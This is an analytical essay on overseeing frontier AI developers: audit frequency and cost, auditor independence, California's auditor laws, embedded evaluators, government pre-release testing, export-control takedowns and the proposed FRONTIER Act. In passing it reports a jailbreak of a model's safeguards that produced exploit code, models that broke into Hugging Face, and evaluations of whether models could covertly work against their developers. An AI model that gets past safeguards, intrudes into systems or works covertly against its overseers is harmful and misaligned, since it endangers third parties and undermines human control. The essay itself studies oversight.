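| April | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organizations | 3.1 and 3.2 | |
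| May | | 3.3 | METR's review of the Risk Report |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | |
| August | | | Risk Report covering events up to July 15 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | | |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | | |

Anthropic introduced at least seven models and changed its policy four times between the end of February and the end of November. If a yearly audit had finished at the start of that period, its findings about who makes decisions might still have been sound at the end, but its findings about filters and dangerous abilities would have concerned a model that was no longer close to Anthropic's best. Even METR's nine-week review was partly out of date when it appeared, since it did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in the meantime.

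Brundage and colleagues recommend checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. An auditor could examine governance and security once or twice a year and review models when something important happens, such as a release or a serious incident. With invented quantities and the paper's cost estimates, Larch could combine one level 2 audit a year with a level 1 review of each of seven new models:

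$1 million + 7 × $300,000 to $600,000 = $3.1 million to $5.2 million

This is at most 0.26% of Larch's $2 billion in revenue, but about 1% for a company with just over $500 million. It is also similar to the estimated cost of continuous oversight at level 3. Time may be a bigger problem than money, because a level 1 review can take months, and the developer might release its next model before the auditor finishes.

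Event-triggered review depends on what counts as an event. Financial auditors have established ideas of how large an error must be to matter, but there is no such consensus on how much an AI model must change before it needs another audit. If the developer decides what counts, it can describe a large change as a minor update.

An auditor can reduce this problem by attaching expiry conditions to each finding. For Heron, it might write that the 95% figure applies only to a named version of the model, in the chat app, with the filter settings of a given date. If Larch changed any of these, the finding would lapse until someone checked it again. Some conditions concern events outside the company. Anthropic listed assumptions under which its argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 would also apply to similar models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude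 on a large scale with weaker safeguards, which could stop being true without Anthropic knowing.

Continuous monitoring can catch changes that a company doesn't announce. Software could record each change to Larch's filters, repeat a small set of tests every day and alert the auditor if the share of blocked requests fell below 90%. Monitoring would require a permanent connection to Larch's systems, which attackers might exploit, and enough staff to investigate the alerts. Automatic tests would also miss dangers that nobody had written a test for, so the auditor would still need to examine the company in depth from time to time.

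## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who licenses them

Few people can examine a frontier developer in depth. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the non-profits and government institutes that specialize in evaluating frontier AI safety had a few hundred full-time employees in total. METR had about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, far more than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

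Most private evaluators specialize in one kind of risk or one method. Apollo works mainly on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on tests of a model's internal workings. An audit of a whole company would need several such groups, with a lead auditor responsible for the result. In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on standards.

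Security, accounting and law firms have many more people. Security firms already test frontier developers' ordinary defenses, but they have less experience with dangers specific to AI, such as theft of model weights. Accountants and lawyers are used to checking records against written rules, which is most of a compliance audit. A large firm could lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical parts.

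### Paid by the company it checks

Philanthropists and the AI companies pay for most of this work. A company that pays its auditor can replace it, so an auditor may soften a report to keep the client. A fixed fee doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still want next year's contract.

Financial auditors in some countries treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay under either limit. If its only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide 20% of its fees. Even with eight, the share would be 12.5%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other work.

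Evaluators funded by philanthropy still depend on companies for access. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this after investigating the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and that they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings. Less established investigators will probably feel the same pressure.

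Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would audit, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Several of these researchers work for evaluation organizations, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

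### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial with 473 of these factories.

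About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the most common pollutant in the study. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

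The Gujarat trial supports changing how AI auditors are chosen and paid, but the effect in AI could be much smaller. Gujarat's auditors were reporting false readings on a large scale, and nothing published suggests that METR or its peers do that. The researchers also introduced several changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument can measure whether the invented company Larch "substantially complied" with its framework. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that the filters on Larch's model Heron block 95% of requests for weapons help, a second auditor can test the filters with a fresh sample of requests and compare the results.

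### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

American public companies still pay their own financial auditors. When the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can bar them from practicing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's collapse as evidence that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations. But Andersen still approved Enron's accounts, so Brundage and colleagues want a similar oversight board for AI auditors.

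Credit ratings show the danger of letting companies shop around. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Shopping can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an independent 20% chance of missing a violation. A company that consults three and uses the most favorable report has a 49% chance of a clean result:

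1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Random assignment prevents AI developers from shopping for auditors, but it works best when auditors are interchangeable. A biology specialist can't replace an expert on deception, so an assigning body would have to choose among those qualified for each job. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to some securities. The final law left the decision to regulators, who didn't adopt the idea. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a similar system for AI in June 2026, which would rate and assign evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping".

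**A common fund**, financed by a levy on developers, would end direct payments from developers to their auditors. If five developers had combined revenue of $50 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million a year, enough for at least nine audit programs like Larch's at the upper estimate of $5.2 million each. But if developers controlled the fund, they could still jointly favor lenient auditors.

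**Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to pay for accurate audits. That reason is weakest for the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

Auditors paid by the government are independent of the developers but depend on politicians for their budgets. The government also has to compete with AI companies for staff.

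Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a single model for choosing and paying auditors, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A levy combined with assignment by a public body seems the most promising, since the company would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. Developers could still object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest, such as one who also works for a rival.

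### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, the first in America on who may audit AI. According to Mondaq, neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts a covered audit in California to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses internal controls or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Larch had followed its framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to do, would presumably count, but a general study of whether Heron could deceive people might not.

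Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. They can't take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. A manager who left Larch in March 2029 after running Heron's tests could not audit those tests until March 2030.

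These rules address obvious conflicts of interest but appear to let developers keep choosing and paying their auditors. Mondaq also mentions no waiting period for an auditor who wants to join a company they have audited, although Brundage and colleagues recommend one for moves in either direction. Without one, an auditor who hopes to work at Larch has a reason not to offend it.

If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Registration mostly requires auditors to describe their services, qualifications and procedures, so it shows little about how good an auditor is.

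SB 813 creates a more selective, voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs must report each year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence. To limit duplicate work, the agency must let IVOs use earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements.

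The law also gives developers a modest reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. If a victim sued Larch after an attacker used Heron, Larch could cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the court could still find it liable. Mondaq notes that the meaning of the phrase is unclear. If courts give much weight to the mere fact of an audit, companies will have a stronger reason to look for a lenient IVO.

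On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027, as the date the auditor registry opens. The order also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies and verify their safety frameworks.

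OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws but would prefer federal standards, according to MLex (2026). BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was creating rules for auditors before technical standards were ready, and that a separate state system would add to fragmentation. Virginia's legislature has directed a commission to recommend a law on licensing independent verifiers, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

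### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
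3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls and monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the internal and external reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, and doesn't specify who counts as independent, what auditors must test or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could hire a friendly evaluator for a week, keep the report secret and still claim to have complied. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as instructions to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

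The board committee could still be useful because it gives auditors someone to report to other than the executives who want to release a model. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's September 12 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is more demanding than the accord. He asks for permanent teams of outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down together, and argues that nobody could trust such an agreement without people inside the companies to verify it. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

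OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. But in the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to sources quoted by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

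On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Other evaluators start with narrower access and need approval to publish. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four groups. The terms differ considerably:

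| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they meet |
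| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. thezvi notes that they are short pilots without access to the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the outside team. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said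 he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

Apollo's terms show how much a company can control without censoring anything. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, and no log showed it, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions.

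Critics of Amodei's proposal, such as Maurice Chiodo, also object to redaction in principle. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to withhold material in its first proposal has already lost the argument on safety. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses this objection. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, its redactions must fall into narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly challenge redactions without revealing the redacted material.

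METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR could still publicly share the unwelcome conclusion that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but readers did not get all the evidence they would need to check it.

Current safeguards do less to address the risk that evaluators will come to identify with the people they work beside. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, but those rules don't prevent friendships. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

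The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed a second notable security incident in 2026 besides the stolen key, and an evaluator who moves between rivals could accidentally reveal valuable methods. But information about a model's training can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous, so a broad rule protecting trade secrets could hide the most important findings.

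Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators and can presumably decline to renew the arrangements. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. That would make access much harder to withdraw, but the conflict of interest would remain unless the law also stopped companies from choosing their evaluators.

### Whether there are enough auditors

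Even six evaluators may be too few for one company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that a team that size would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

A rough calculation with invented team sizes gives an idea of the demand. Suppose eight developers each need the following every year:

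| Work | People needed for eight developers |
|---|---|
| Six embedded evaluators per company, all year | 48 |
| One detailed audit per company, ten people for six months | 40 |
| Seven model reviews per company, four people for two months each | 37 |
| **Total** | **125** |

A few hundred specialists could in theory cover this, but more than 100 of them work for the British government. The 48 embedded evaluators alone would roughly equal the highest estimate of METR's staff in January. The shortage would also be worse in some fields than overall, because an expert on deception can't fill a gap in biology. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

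A shortage of auditors would do the most damage if developers needed an audit before releasing a model. Large companies with established evaluators could keep releasing models while newcomers waited for an evaluator. The Illinois audit requirement avoids this problem because it doesn't delay releases and exempts smaller developers.

California's liability rule could still favor large companies. Larch can easily afford an audit to cite in court, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue may not be able to, and could look careless by comparison. Letting IVOs reuse earlier audits reduces the cost, but mainly for companies that have already been audited.

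Licensing can also protect established auditors. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, which gives accounting firms an advantage over new evaluation groups that may know much more about AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation with several tiers and specialties. A small biology group could then qualify for biology work without showing that it can audit a whole company. They would also let people who recently left an AI company do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. This would bring in scarce expertise sooner, but it would make disclosing shareholdings especially important.

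## Government testing and the power to stop a release

Governments may have the power to test a frontier model, demand information about it, or forbid its release and use, but they often have one of these powers without the others. American and British officials test models only with the developer's consent, and no US federal law requires a developer to get permission before a release. Yet in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline three days after releasing them.

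| Government | Test a model | Demand information | Forbid or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By agreement | Through general powers, such as consumer protection investigations | No general power, but has used export controls |
| United Kingdom | By agreement | No power specific to frontier AI | No power specific to frontier AI |
| European Union | Can require access | Yes | Yes |
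| China | Requires an assessment before many public launches | Yes | Yes |

The Federal Trade Commission has used its general powers to investigate several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expected the agency to compel testimony and documents. The agency could obtain a company's test records this way, but not a model to test.

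### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release under voluntary agreements. Developers give government specialists early access to look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. No law sets a minimum time for the tests or entitles the testers to a version of the model without filters.

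A bad test result has no automatic consequence. The agency tells the developer, which can fix the problem, delay the release or release the model anyway. A good result also doesn't certify that the model is safe. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, both governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release on June 9, 2026. None found a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department still acted against the model three days after the release.

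### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, changed the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk, according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Officials considered mandatory review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that developers might have to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode.

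President Trump chose a voluntary system instead. His June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

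The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using this system to create a mandatory license. It imposes no penalty on a developer that never shows its model to the NSA.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train on published ones and attackers could learn from them. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because companies that haven't seen the rules can't easily prepare for a review. The administration reviewed its finished framework with leading companies on August 4 but did not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly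 release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework to write its own rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI laboratories were also unhappy.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive work. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

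Officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. The administration disagreed, and a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

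On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that he withdrew the controls four days later, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often.

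The government could therefore stop a release in practice, but the directive gave no details of its security concern, and nobody had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how hard they are to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

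### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

The government also influenced OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, without a legal order. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shown officials the model's abilities beforehand. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

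The evidence for the details is weaker. An unnamed source told Axios that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies took part in the preview, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

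After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model publicly two days later. A source called this a green light from the administration. A White House official denied that, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on releases (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a rival's models offline, which gave it a strong reason to agree. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI had no written finding to dispute and no deadline after which the restriction would lapse.

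Restricting the release also did not limit the model's use inside OpenAI. In July, the model was one of the two that broke into Hugging Face.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would replace this improvised arrangement with a written procedure. It followed their broader discussion draft, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The new bill, US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers of developer, and the duties accumulate:

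| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; annual compliance audit; register with the government |
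| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous adequacy assessment by a licensed organization |

A developer must meet both financial tests, so a laboratory that had spent $15 billion but earned only $40 million would not count as large. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This seems backwards for compute, since better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

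The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer decide alone how much to promise. The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but auditors would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. A developer that broke its framework could be fined up to $1 million a day. If the invented company Larch left Heron's missed test undone for 30 days, the maximum fine would be $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both be reportable incidents even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in the state laws.

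The government would license the assessors (independent verification organizations, or IVOs, as in California) rather than the models. An IVO would report at least every six months on whether a very large developer's protection was adequate, covering internal use as well as public release. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

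Protection is good enough, under the bill, if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. With invented figures, take a model that brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion:

1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The model would pass, although many people would reject a 1% chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits. The people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. The result also depends on forecasts of benefits, which developers have a strong incentive to overstate.

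A very large developer would still choose its IVO. To discourage lenient assessments, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrections are required, but the bill itself sets no penalty for a developer that declines to make one. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this would leave the decision to release a dangerous model with a company that wants to release it.

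**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could override that decision by suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use too, so it could have applied to a case like the Hugging Face breach if the danger was great enough. The minimum level of harm is the same as in the state laws. The timetable for a provisional order would run as follows, if each side took as long as it could:

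| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, without notice if the danger is too urgent |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

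Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

The Secretary would have to inform Congress of any order within three days but would have to publish only final ones. A developer couldn't go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, about as long as a leading model typically stays ahead of its rivals.

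This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws would probably not meet that standard, so the government could not have used the new power against Fable 5. But it might still have used export controls by arguing that it was worried about foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe.

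The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties make up most of the California, New York and Illinois acts. States could still enforce general laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI. The ban would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, so for up to a year neither the states nor the federal government might be able to enforce those duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the ban would never expire.

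### Where the federal proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act had not advanced by September 10, according to MLex. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) still described it as under consideration on October 26. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Some members of Congress want the government to do more. In a March statement, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called an earlier White House plan for AI legislation a "half-measure" that would block state laws without strong accountability for AI companies (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework*).

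Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a separate bill that would make testing mandatory. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress has not passed that bill either.

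For now, the administration relies on voluntary promises. On December 3, officials met with the companies that had signed the White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could start work a month before those standards are in place.

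### Europe and China

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest legal route from testing a model to withdrawing it. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks the same fine as for other violations.

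A developer can release a model in Europe without waiting for approval, so these powers don't amount to licensing. The Commission would usually act after release, which may be too late if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

China controls some releases in advance. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment deals largely with the service's output, including politically forbidden content. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. China's experience therefore shows that a government can make companies wait for approval, but provides little evidence about whether approval prevents catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

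### Whether developers should need a license

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a frontier model until a public agency had approved it. OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The main argument for licensing is that the agency has no product to sell. OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards for Astra were good enough, and a regulator could have made that decision instead. The requirement would also apply to every developer in the country, so a careful company would not lose its lead to a domestic rival with weaker safeguards.

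Drug regulators can block a product's release, but they judge it against an intended use, which a frontier model lacks. An agency could still license models based on tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but those tests would need to be good enough to rule the dangers out. Such tests often don't exist, as the uncertain results for Anthropic's recent models show.

Aviation regulators oversee complicated machines that manufacturers understand best. US regulators have coped partly by letting manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. They certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers' staff even more, so it would have to pay enough to attract its own experts, as Britain has begun to do.

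Reviews would also have to be much faster than in medicine, where the standard American review of a new drug takes the better part of a year. Suppose that eight developers each release seven models a year and that ten people spend 30 days on each:

8 × 7 × 10 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 46 people

That number is manageable only if releases are evenly spread. If all eight developers submitted a model in the same month, the agency would need 80. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests depends on the agency's staffing, because a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed agency could hold up every release, including those that help defenders fix their software.

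Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a regulator is doing its job. American drug regulators publish much of their reasoning after approving a drug. An AI regulator would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could publish its criteria and the general grounds for each decision. Without these, outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was blocked because it was dangerous or because its developer had annoyed the government. In the Fable 5 case, officials gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and followed no public standard, which makes political misuse a practical concern whatever their motives were. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

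Opponents such as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, regard government sign-off as more intrusive than the federal AI policy Trump abandoned in 2025. Licensing would favor companies that have the money to wait. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, which a start-up might not be able to do. Choosing the first customers also gives those customers an advantage, since the 20 or so companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had the model almost two weeks before their competitors. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, but American licensing would not stop foreign developers from publishing capable models that anyone can download.

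For models that a developer keeps on its own servers, mandatory testing and a well-defined emergency power seem better than a general license, because the government can act on new evidence and the developer can withdraw the model within hours, as Anthropic did. These measures are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest for open-weight models near a dangerous threshold, where a mistaken release is permanent and a delay of a month or two does comparatively little harm.
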